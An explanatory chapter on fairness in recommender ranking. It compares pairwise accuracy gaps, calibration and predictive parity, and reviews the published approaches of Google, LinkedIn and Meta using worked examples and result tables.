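Treating groups differently may not be worthwhile in every setting. In *Yielding Fairness*, Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied rules that pass or block accounts according to the value and losses each is likely to produce. They tested the rules on public data, including insurance, credit and mortgage records. An account has grounds for complaint when the rule blocks it but another accepted standard, such as expected harm alone, would have let it through at the same overall cost. The researchers penalised such blocks, either equally for everyone or at rates that varied by group. Across ten data sources, the group-specific penalties had no statistically significant average advantage. Their measure wasn't pairwise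 accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence about feeds.

### How recalibration undoes the repair

Suppose a platform adopts the adjustment that ties group *b*'s 0.07 items with group *a*'s 0.10 items. The adjusted scores are no longer calibrated for group *b*, since users click 7% of its items that now score 0.10. An engineer who notices this will want to recalibrate and has two obvious ways to do it.

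| Scores | *a* items clicked 10% | *b* items clicked 7% | A(a,b) | A(b,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| After the adjustment | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Recalibrated within each group | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Recalibrated with one shared curve | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Recalibrating within each group replaces each score with the click rate of that group's items at that score. This restores the original scores and the original gap. The same happens after any adjustment that keeps the order within groups and merges no scores, because the items that shared a score before the adjustment still share one after it. Retraining with a penalty or a constraint can also change the order within a group, and recalibration won't reverse that change. But it will again rank items from different groups against each other by click rate.

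A shared curve's output depends only on the score. Users click 8.5% of all items that score 0.10, so the curve changes that score to 0.085 for both groups. The new order stays the same and the scores are calibrated overall, but the curve underrates group *a*'s items by 1.5 percentage points and overrates group *b*'s by the same amount.

Even a shared calibration curve can interfere with the adjustment. If the adjustment had put the 0.07 items strictly above the 0.10 items, the click rate would fall as the score rose. Isotonic regression, a common calibration method that fits the best curve that never falls, would then give both sets of items the same score.

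Engineers can undo the adjustment without intending to, since calibration is often a separate layer that they refit on fresh logs. A tool such as the one Tax and colleagues describe detects regions of the feature space where predictions are off. It would find and correct group *b*'s inflated scores if its features included the group or good proxies for it.

A rising calibration curve can vary from one query to the next without reordering any list, because all the items in a list share the query. It can change the order only if it differs between items in the same list. *MLPlatt*, which preserves the ranker's order, calibrated better on two e-commerce datasets when it included features of the context.

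### One number for the forecast, another for the order

One solution is to give each item two numbers, a calibrated probability for bids, prices and thresholds, and a separate score for ordering. In the worked example, a *b* item would have a probability of 0.07 and an ordering score of 0.10. If each click is worth a dollar, the platform correctly values each showing at 7 cents instead of 10. It can also use the probabilities to work out how many clicks it loses by using the new order, which it couldn't do after overwriting them.

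LinkedIn's search already separates the two, for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* describes a calibration layer that takes the raw ranking score and produces one general probability and 25 others, one for each place the item might appear. In job search, adding the place raised the AUROC of click predictions from 0.670 to 0.710. Much of that gain may come from how strongly the place itself affects clicks, rather than from better predictions about the jobs themselves.

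When a platform uses a probability and a separate ordering score for each item, a group calibration check on the probabilities doesn't test the order. The platform has to check the ordering score as well. Any correction that depends on an item's group still needs group labels at serving time.

In feeds that sum several predictions, the natural place for the correction is after the sum. Inflating one prediction for group *b* instead would shift the order by an amount that depends on that prediction's weight, and retuning the weights could shift it again. Beutel and colleagues' penalty applies to the combined score, but training can reduce the penalty by distorting any of the predictions in the sum.

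Changing the weights is another way to narrow the gap. If group *b*'s posts draw few likes but long reading times, a larger weight on reading time moves them up the ranking and leaves every prediction calibrated. Hsu and colleagues tune weights in a similar way, using an automated search that trades total benefit against the difference between groups. Their groups consist of viewers, but the same search could use a pairwise gap between groups of items. The objection is that the weights are supposed to express what users value, so changing them for another purpose changes the objective of the whole feed.

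Much recent work aims for a single score that is both calibrated and good at ordering. Pairwise training alone can't provide this, since its loss depends only on differences between scores, and adding the same amount to every score in a list changes nothing. Adding ordinary log loss fixes the level. The two losses needn't conflict. On pairs with exactly one click, and with independent clicks, the standard pairwise loss is lowest when the difference between two scores is

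$$\log\frac{p_j(1-p_{j'})}{p_{j'}(1-p_j)},$$

which is the difference between the items' log-odds of a click. Exact click rates therefore minimise both losses at once, if the model is flexible enough to express them. For the same reason, a calibrated ranking loss doesn't remove a pairwise gap: at its optimum it returns the exact scores, with whatever gap they have.

Building calibration into training can still produce a better model. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), which does this for an ad ranker, reports an AUC of 0.784 on public data from the advertising firm Criteo, against 0.776 for the best alternative, and about a third less calibration error. Results were similar on Avazu, a second public dataset.

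### Better information instead of a new order

The score transforms, xOrder and FairPOT leave the model unchanged and only rearrange the items. Penalties and constraints can change which features a model relies on, which may have helped in the W3C data, but they add no new features. Adding information, by contrast, can narrow the gap and raise accuracy together.

Suppose engineers find a feature that splits the group *b* items scored 0.07 into halves with click rates of 0.11 and 0.03. The scores remain group-calibrated. A(a,b) becomes 0.73 and A(b,a) becomes 0.79, so the gap shrinks from 0.46 to 0.06 and changes sign. Accuracy over all inter-group pairs rises from 0.74 to 0.75, whereas the reordering at the start of this section lowered it to 0.69. A less favorable split would narrow the gap less, and new information about group *a* alone could widen it.

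Hallman's reranker at eBay shows what this can look like in production, though it had nothing to do with groups. A pairwise model ranked items well within a query, but the same score meant different things in different queries, so a simple calibration curve would not have made it usable. Hallman kept the calibrated pointwise probability and added the item's rank according to the pairwise model:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{final}})=\alpha\,\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{init}})+\beta_r .$$

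Here $\operatorname{logit}$ means log-odds, $r$ is the rank and $\beta_r$ is a correction learned for each rank. The model rescores about 100 items per query. eBay previously used a mixture of the two models, whose output wasn't a probability. Compared with that mixture, ranking by an updated pointwise model alone raised ad revenue but cut one measure of engagement by 5.5%. With the reranker, that measure rose by 1.5% and ad revenue still went up. The figures come from two separate live tests, so the comparison is approximate.

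The smaller gap came with the larger calibration error mentioned earlier, and Hallman plans to test another calibration layer after the reranker. If that layer applied the same increasing function to every item, it would not change their order by predicted sale probability. But ads also compete on revenue per sale, so correcting the probabilities could still change which ad wins a slot.

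## What Google, LinkedIn and Meta researchers chose

Google's researchers closed a pairwise fairness gap on a live recommender and accepted some conflict with calibration. LinkedIn made predictive parity its default, and Meta's researchers have argued for similar tests.

### Google: closing the gap for a small group of items

Beutel and colleagues tested their correlation penalty on a large, unnamed production recommender. Its ranking model, a neural network trained continuously on new data, predicted clicks and several kinds of later engagement. The subgroup they were worried about made up about 0.2% of all items. They used half of their randomised pairs to compute the penalty and the other half to evaluate the result. They picked the model they reported at random from several test models instead of choosing the best one.

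| Pairs compared | Other items' advantage before | Other items' advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |

These percentages are ratios. The first means that accuracy for other items was 1.356 times accuracy for the subgroup's items. Google considered the accuracies themselves too sensitive to publish. If accuracy for other items was 0.80, for example, accuracy for the subgroup's items was 0.59, a gap of 0.21. Since no accuracy can exceed 1, the gap was at most 0.26 before the change and less than 0.03 after it.

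The penalty didn't target pairs within a group. The difference between the groups on those pairs seems to come mostly from the subgroup's items, which are hard to tell apart because they resemble one another. When Beutel and colleagues removed pairs of very similar items, they found no meaningful difference between the groups.

The ratios also give a rough estimate of how the penalty affected each group. Because the subgroup is so small, a clicked item is almost always paired with an item from outside it. The "all pairs" row therefore measures both groups' clicked items against much the same competition, and the subgroup's did only about 8% worse. Most of the 35.6% came from pairs in which the user clicked an item outside the subgroup and passed over one inside it. The ranker was about 25% more accurate on those pairs than on pairs with both items outside the subgroup. If accuracy on pairs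 outside the subgroup stayed the same, the penalty raised the subgroup's inter-group accuracy by about 6% and cut the other items' by about 20%, which means it moved unclicked subgroup items up much more than clicked ones.

Beutel and colleagues interpret the drop more favourably. The model's accuracy for other items against the subgroup ended up close to its accuracy for those items against each other, which suggests to them that it had stopped exploiting the difference between the groups.

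### Why the subgroup now ranks first more often than users prefer it

Beutel and colleagues also measured exposure, which they define as how often the ranker puts one group's item above the other's, regardless of which the user prefers. Before the change, exposure roughly matched how often users clicked each group's items in the randomised pairs. Afterwards, the ranker put subgroup items first considerably more often than users preferred them.

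Arithmetic explains both findings. Suppose that in 100 inter-group pairs, users click the other item 60 times and the subgroup item 40 times. If the ranker also puts the subgroup item first 40 times, it must make the same number of mistakes against each group. With 12 mistakes each way, it is right in 48 of the 60 pairs where users click the other item (0.80) and in 28 of the 40 where they click the subgroup item (0.70). The accuracies differ because the same number of mistakes is a higher error rate for the group with fewer clicks. To bring both accuracies to 0.75, the ranker has to put the subgroup item first in 30 of the 40 pairs where users click it and in 15 of the 60 where they don't, for a total of 45 rather than 40. Any imperfect ranker with equal accuracy for both groups will put the less-clicked group first more often than users click it.

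The paper reports a significant gap at every level of engagement. But at the highest level, clicks split almost evenly between the groups, so matched exposure should have left almost no gap there. Either the match was loose or the exposure figures come from different pairs.

Matched exposure doesn't show that the original model was calibrated, either. In the worked example with base rates of 6% and 4%, the calibrated ranker put the *a* item first in 75% of pairs, although that item got the click in only 61% of the pairs with one click. The paper has no calibration curves by group, before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much the penalty reduced calibration. Beutel and colleagues describe a general tension between the two standards, which they hope more accurate models will ease, and call the result a "reasonable trade-off" for the time being.

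Overall engagement was neutral in most of the live experiments. This is reassuring for a subgroup this small, but it is little evidence about larger ones. If the subgroup supplies 0.2% of candidates, a list of 500 contains one subgroup item on average, and moving that item up lowers each item it passes by one place. The same penalty applied to a group that supplies half the candidates could reorder nearly every list.

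Google chose its method in large part because it had few group labels and some alternatives were hard to train. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), which describes related work on a Google classifier, reports that adversarial training was sometimes unstable, while training with a correlation penalty was reliable. In adversarial training, a second model learns to predict the group from the first model's output, and the first learns to prevent this. Larger models also improved the fairness measures, which fits the earlier finding that better information can narrow a gap without reordering.

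The 2019 ranking paper doesn't say whether Google went on to use the penalty for all its users. Its figures pool users, so they may be subject to the reversal between pooled and per-user results that Prost and colleagues, a Google team that included Beutel, described in 2022.

### LinkedIn: parity in the model, equity in the product

Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, start with a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the people qualified for the job, the list is an accurate prediction. Someone who thinks that past barriers kept women from qualifying may still want more of them on it. They call the aim of accurate prediction equal treatment and the aim of correcting for past barriers equity. LinkedIn makes model builders responsible for equal treatment and product designers responsible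 for equity. They argue that engineers shouldn't have to make such a consequential trade-off because they don't know enough about each product's setting.

LinkedIn's default requirement for a model depends on whether the model allocates something scarce. Places in a recruiter's results are scarce, and so are places in the feed for creators. In these cases LinkedIn requires predictive parity, so that equally qualified people get similar scores whatever their group. For people viewing a feed or searching for jobs, it requires only that the service meet a minimum standard for every group.

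Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that parity may preserve the status quo and may harm under-represented groups, but they call choosing it a "conscious choice". They argue that if the models add no bias of their own, product teams can work on equity separately. They don't want boosts for particular groups inside a model, partly because models change over time and may lack monitoring, and partly because the legal and social reasons for a boost can change too.

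Product teams have other ways to promote fairness. LinkedIn tells recruiters when women are under-represented in a search, and lets them hide candidates' names and photos. The paper also suggests reserving part of the screen for under-represented people, with the model selecting who appears there. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) reports that LinkedIn researchers described in 2019 a production system that reordered recruiters' search results to balance them by gender.

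Parity does not help qualified people when the model has too little data to recommend them. If a group's members have rarely used the site, the model may score all of them near zero, so they are not shown and their scores are not corrected. The paper proposes exploration to fix this. In its example, LinkedIn keeps parity in 95% of sessions and uses the other 5% to show members who might be qualified but on whom it has too little data. Those who turn out to be good matches enter the training data and are later recommended without exploration. A researcher who was recommended 75 men and 25 women might eventually be recommended 75 men and 40 women. These numbers are hypothetical, and the paper reports no such result. It also warns that the shares might stop changing because the model cannot learn from the new data, rather than because it has found everyone who is qualified.

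### People Also Viewed

The paper's case study is a box on profile pages that recommends other profiles, the second-largest source of profile views on LinkedIn. Recommending women led to more new connections than recommending men with the same score, which means the model was under-predicting for women.

The team first looked for a cause. Women made up 45% of the recommended members in the data, so there was no serious shortage of examples of women. An audit found no unjustified features in the model. The team then fitted a small decision tree to the model's errors. The tree divided the data into eight sets with errors as different as possible, and gender was among the features that best separated them. This shows where the errors were, but the paper never identifies their cause.

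Next came attempts to close the gap offline. The table shows the main ones, with AUC as the measure of overall accuracy.

| Attempt | Remaining parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Many more member features | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Features chosen by a causal method | 11.8% | 65.2% |
| Features chosen by a "prediction drift" method | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| Many more features, plus gender | 4.6% | 66.8% |
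| Gender as the only new feature | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Separate calibration for men and women | 0% | 66.3% |

The final correction recalibrates the scores within each gender. Adding many features made the model more accurate than this correction did, but left almost the whole gap. The two selection methods reduced the gap slightly more, although the team wrote that no selection strategy reduced it. The team concluded that using gender was justified. The gap of exactly zero after the final correction is suspiciously good, and might mean that the team tested the correction on the data it had used to fit it.

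The live test is better evidence. The gap shrank there too, and total profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, rose by a statistically significant 2%. One would expect this if the old scores had undervalued women. Recalibrating within each gender usually doesn't change the order within that gender, so the rise in AUC must come mostly from ranking men and women more accurately relative to each other.

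The correction shows more women's profiles, which could expose them to unwanted messages. The team therefore compared what happened after recommendations from each model.

| Response | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a connection request | 20.3% | 23.4% | 21.9% | 25.1% |
| Replied to a message | 31.3% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| Reported a request as unwanted | 47 per million | 46 per million | 83 per million | 92 per million |

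The main text concludes that there were no unintended consequences, but discusses only the women's figures. The rise in reports by men appears in an appendix. It may well be noise, since reports are so rare, and the paper gives no margins of error to help judge this. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also say the comparison is imperfect, because the same member could appear in corrected lists for some viewers and uncorrected lists for others.

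The paper gives no pairwise accuracies. Correcting a real under-prediction may narrow, widen or reverse a pairwise gap, depending on the groups' outcome rates. So this is a success for predictive parity, but LinkedIn didn't have to choose between the two standards here.

### Testing parity when a few people supply much of the data

*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents both the correction and a test for parity. Standard tests assume that rows of data are independent, but one person on a social network can supply thousands of rows.

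Suppose 1,000 women each have one post with a score of 0.05 shown once, and users click on 5% of these posts. Another ten women each have one post with the same score shown 100 times, and users click on 20% of those showings. Pooling all 2,000 showings gives a click rate of 12.5%, so the model seems to undervalue women's posts badly. If each woman counts equally, the average click rate is 5.1%, and the score is about right for the typical woman.

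DiCiccio and colleagues count each person equally by dividing each row's weight by the number of rows from that person. At each score, their test estimates a group's average outcome from rows with similar scores. It then compares the groups at several scores, with a stricter significance level to allow for the repeated comparisons. In a simulation with 50,000 rows per group, they added 10,000 rows from ten people. A test that treated rows as independent then gave the opposite result about which group the scores favoured, while theirs recovered the original pattern.

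In general, a model cannot satisfy both a test that counts people equally and one that counts showings equally. Counting people equally stops a few prolific creators from determining whether the ranking is judged fair to their whole group. But an auction or a forecast of total clicks needs the click rate per showing, which is how this reference defines calibration, so scores that pass LinkedIn's test can still be wrong for those purposes.

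DiCiccio and colleagues also noticed a loophole in the definition of parity. If a lender scores every man below one half and every woman above it, no man and woman share a score, so parity holds whatever their default rates are. The researchers therefore also require that when members of two groups have different scores, the higher score must go with the higher average outcome. Lemma 1's model, which uses only group averages, meets this requirement too, so the stricter definition still allows the largest possible pairwise gap.

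For feeds that rank items by a weighted sum of several predictions, the paper proposes replacing each prediction with the expected outcome given all the predictions and the group. The sum then has parity whatever the weights, which is useful because engineers keep retuning them. However, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of predictions. Because recalibration may not move any items, DiCiccio and colleagues also suggest measuring how far a group's average position would change if every score were calibrated. This measure would be more informative to a creator than a calibration curve.

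### Caution about group data

LinkedIn uses gender in corrections only as a last resort, partly for legal reasons. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say that law and policy offer no clear process for corrections that rely on demographic data. Their procedure therefore requires engineers to try everything else first, then make the smallest change that works and test it for side effects.

Measuring unfairness between groups is easier than correcting it. More than 10 million members have told LinkedIn something about their identity, and most engineers cannot see the answers. The engineers send their model's scores to a separate system, which returns the fairness figures. LinkedIn could also add random errors to the group labels before measuring, because an average can be adjusted for a known error rate. It rejects using these altered labels to correct scores, because some people would get the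 adjustment meant for the other group, and the company would know that it was giving them wrong scores.

In late 2025 many women on LinkedIn said their posts reached more people after they changed their profile's gender to male or made themselves seem more masculine. According to a *Washington Post* story in Business Report (2025), LinkedIn replied that it does not use age, race or gender to decide how visible posts are. Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI and a co-author of the 2023 paper, said that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how a member's content appears in search or the feed. Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn are changing their account to 'male'* quotes the company as saying that it checked some of the posts and found that gender had not influenced their distribution.

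LinkedIn evidently still tests for fairness. It told TechCrunch (*OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*) that it uses demographic data only for tests, such as whether posts by different creators "compete on equal footing". That phrase could describe a test of parity, a test of near-tied pairs, or even a pairwise test.

Jain's statement also implies that the feed does not use the kind of correction used in People Also Viewed, because that correction would make a member's scores depend on gender. But a model that ignores gender can still be biased. People Also Viewed undervalued women until LinkedIn added gender as a feature.

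The members' experiments don't establish bias, though. Their posts differed in more than the gender on the profile, and one person quoted by TechCrunch thought unknown variables probably explained the increases. The Independent reports that Cass Cooper, a Black writer, saw her engagement fall after the switch, and she thought this was because she was now presenting as a Black man. Such prejudice could reach the ranker through viewers' clicks, even if the ranker never uses a member's race or gender.

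### Meta: the same standard for every group

Bakalar and colleagues, writing when Meta was still called Facebook, ask first what each kind of mistake costs. In their example, a doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy. If a missed case is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is lowest when the doctor treats everyone whose chance of cancer is above

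$$\frac{1}{1+c},$$

which is 20% here. The result doesn't depend on how common the cancer is, so the same cut-off is best for men and for women. In the paper's figures, the doctor then misses 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's. Equalising those rates would mean treating some men who are better off untreated, or leaving some women untreated who should have chemotherapy.

The paper applies the same reasoning to the removal of bullying posts. If one group posts more bullying than another, equal error rates would usually require a more lenient cut-off for that group, as if its bullying did less harm. Error rates also suffer from inframarginality, so a group can lower its rate of wrongful removals by posting many birthday greetings. People could exploit an equal-error rule by posting lots of obvious harassment, which the system catches easily. The group's share of missed cases would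 fall, and the system would have to become more lenient to bring it back up.

A pairwise fairness rule has a similar weakness. Suppose that for every two posts group *b* has in the worked example, it adds one that nobody clicks. The ranker puts the added posts at the bottom, so A(a,b) rises from 0.92 to 0.95, while A(b,a) stays at 0.46. A platform that had to close this wider gap would rank group *b*'s other posts higher. In practice, retrieval would probably remove many of the worthless posts before they reached the ranker.

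The comparison with medicine is limited. Both kinds of mistake harm the patient, so one cut-off can be best for everybody, whereas giving one creator a place in a feed takes it from another. Bakalar and colleagues recognise that some decisions set one person's interests against another's, and say that the company must then decide openly how much weight to give each person's losses. Their rule of equal cut-offs applies only if the company decides that a mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects. Ranking by click rate relies on the same judgement, because it counts every misplaced pair equally.

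They also object to adding a fairness term to a model's training, as Google did. They say this necessarily makes the model less accurate and hides the real problem, such as missing data, missing features or the wrong target. "Necessarily" is too strong, since Google saw no overall loss of engagement in most tests, though only for a tiny group. A search for the real problem may also fail. LinkedIn's team checked the data and the features, added new features, and in the end corrected the scores by gender without knowing what had gone wrong.

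LinkedIn's and Meta's views are less independent than they look, because Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela co-wrote the Facebook paper and is the first author of LinkedIn's. Sam Corbett-Davies, whose criticism of error rates appeared earlier, also worked on the Facebook paper and on Meta's later paper on matched pair calibration. In the matched pair paper, Korevaar and colleagues argue that fairness to items usually depends on whether a ranker scores them too high or too low relative to their competitors in the same query. They decline to settle the debate between calibration and error rates. Their demonstration uses public film ratings, so it isn't evidence that Meta tests its own feeds this way.

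### Calibrating over many groups at Meta

There is better evidence of how Meta handles calibration itself in production. A 2025 method by Tax and colleagues trains a set of decision trees to correct a model's predictions, using the item's features and the model's prediction as inputs. Each correction can create new errors elsewhere, so the method repeats the process on its own output until the loss on separate data stops falling.

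Besides running live tests, Tax and colleagues compared 120 production models on an internal Meta platform with and without the method. Log loss improved for 89% of them. For the median model, a standard measure of calibration error fell by 54%, while AUC rose by only 0.17%. Most models therefore ordered cases about as well as before, although a large change for a small group could have little effect on AUC. The paper doesn't report pairwise accuracy between groups or how many of the models rank feeds.

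Many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups needed protection, so the method asks only for a list of features. They also refused any loss on the accuracy measures they associate with business results. Meta adopted the method mainly because it improved models, and any benefit to fairness was a side effect. Despite its safeguards, the method can make predictions worse if users' behaviour changes after training. A tenth of the 120 models lost at least 2% on one accuracy measure, mostly because engineers had set up the data wrongly.

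### Costs, data and blind spots

Google's choice disadvantages the makers of items outside the subgroup, and users who wanted those items but now find a subgroup item ranked above them. In People Also Viewed, the men whom the old scores had overvalued moved down the ranking, while viewers seem to have benefited. LinkedIn's default changes nothing when scores are already accurate, so the model's uncertainty still hurts the creators of wanted items in the less-clicked group. Meta's approach does the same, unless a product or policy team decides that mistakes against that group matter more.

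The three methods need different information about groups. Google moved items away from their click rates but needed no group labels when ranking them. To treat men and women equally, LinkedIn had to look up each recommended member's gender. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that this looks like a paradox, but answer that without the correction, the same score meant different things for men and for women. Meta's method doesn't need a list of groups, but it cannot protect a group that none of its features reveals. Bakalar and colleagues say that platforms rarely collect data on race or religion, and that missing data has sometimes prevented them from checking for bias at all.

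Three cases from earlier sections show what each kind of test would overlook.

| Case | Pairwise gap (Google) | Parity pooled over queries (LinkedIn) | Near-tied pairs (Meta researchers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, with base rates of 6% and 4% | 0.46 against group *b* | Passes | Passes |
| Korevaar and colleagues' invented lists, which undervalue one type of item in every query | 0.04 against that type | Passes | Fails |
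| Rastogi and Joachims' college, which fills up before anyone reads a minority file | 0.08 in the minority's favour | Passes | No close pairs to test |

None of them detects the problem in the college case, because the problem is that the model has little information about the minority applicants. Among the three companies' published approaches, only LinkedIn's exploration sessions are designed to find such people. LinkedIn counts exploration as part of its equity work, but the 2023 paper leaves most details of that work to a later publication.
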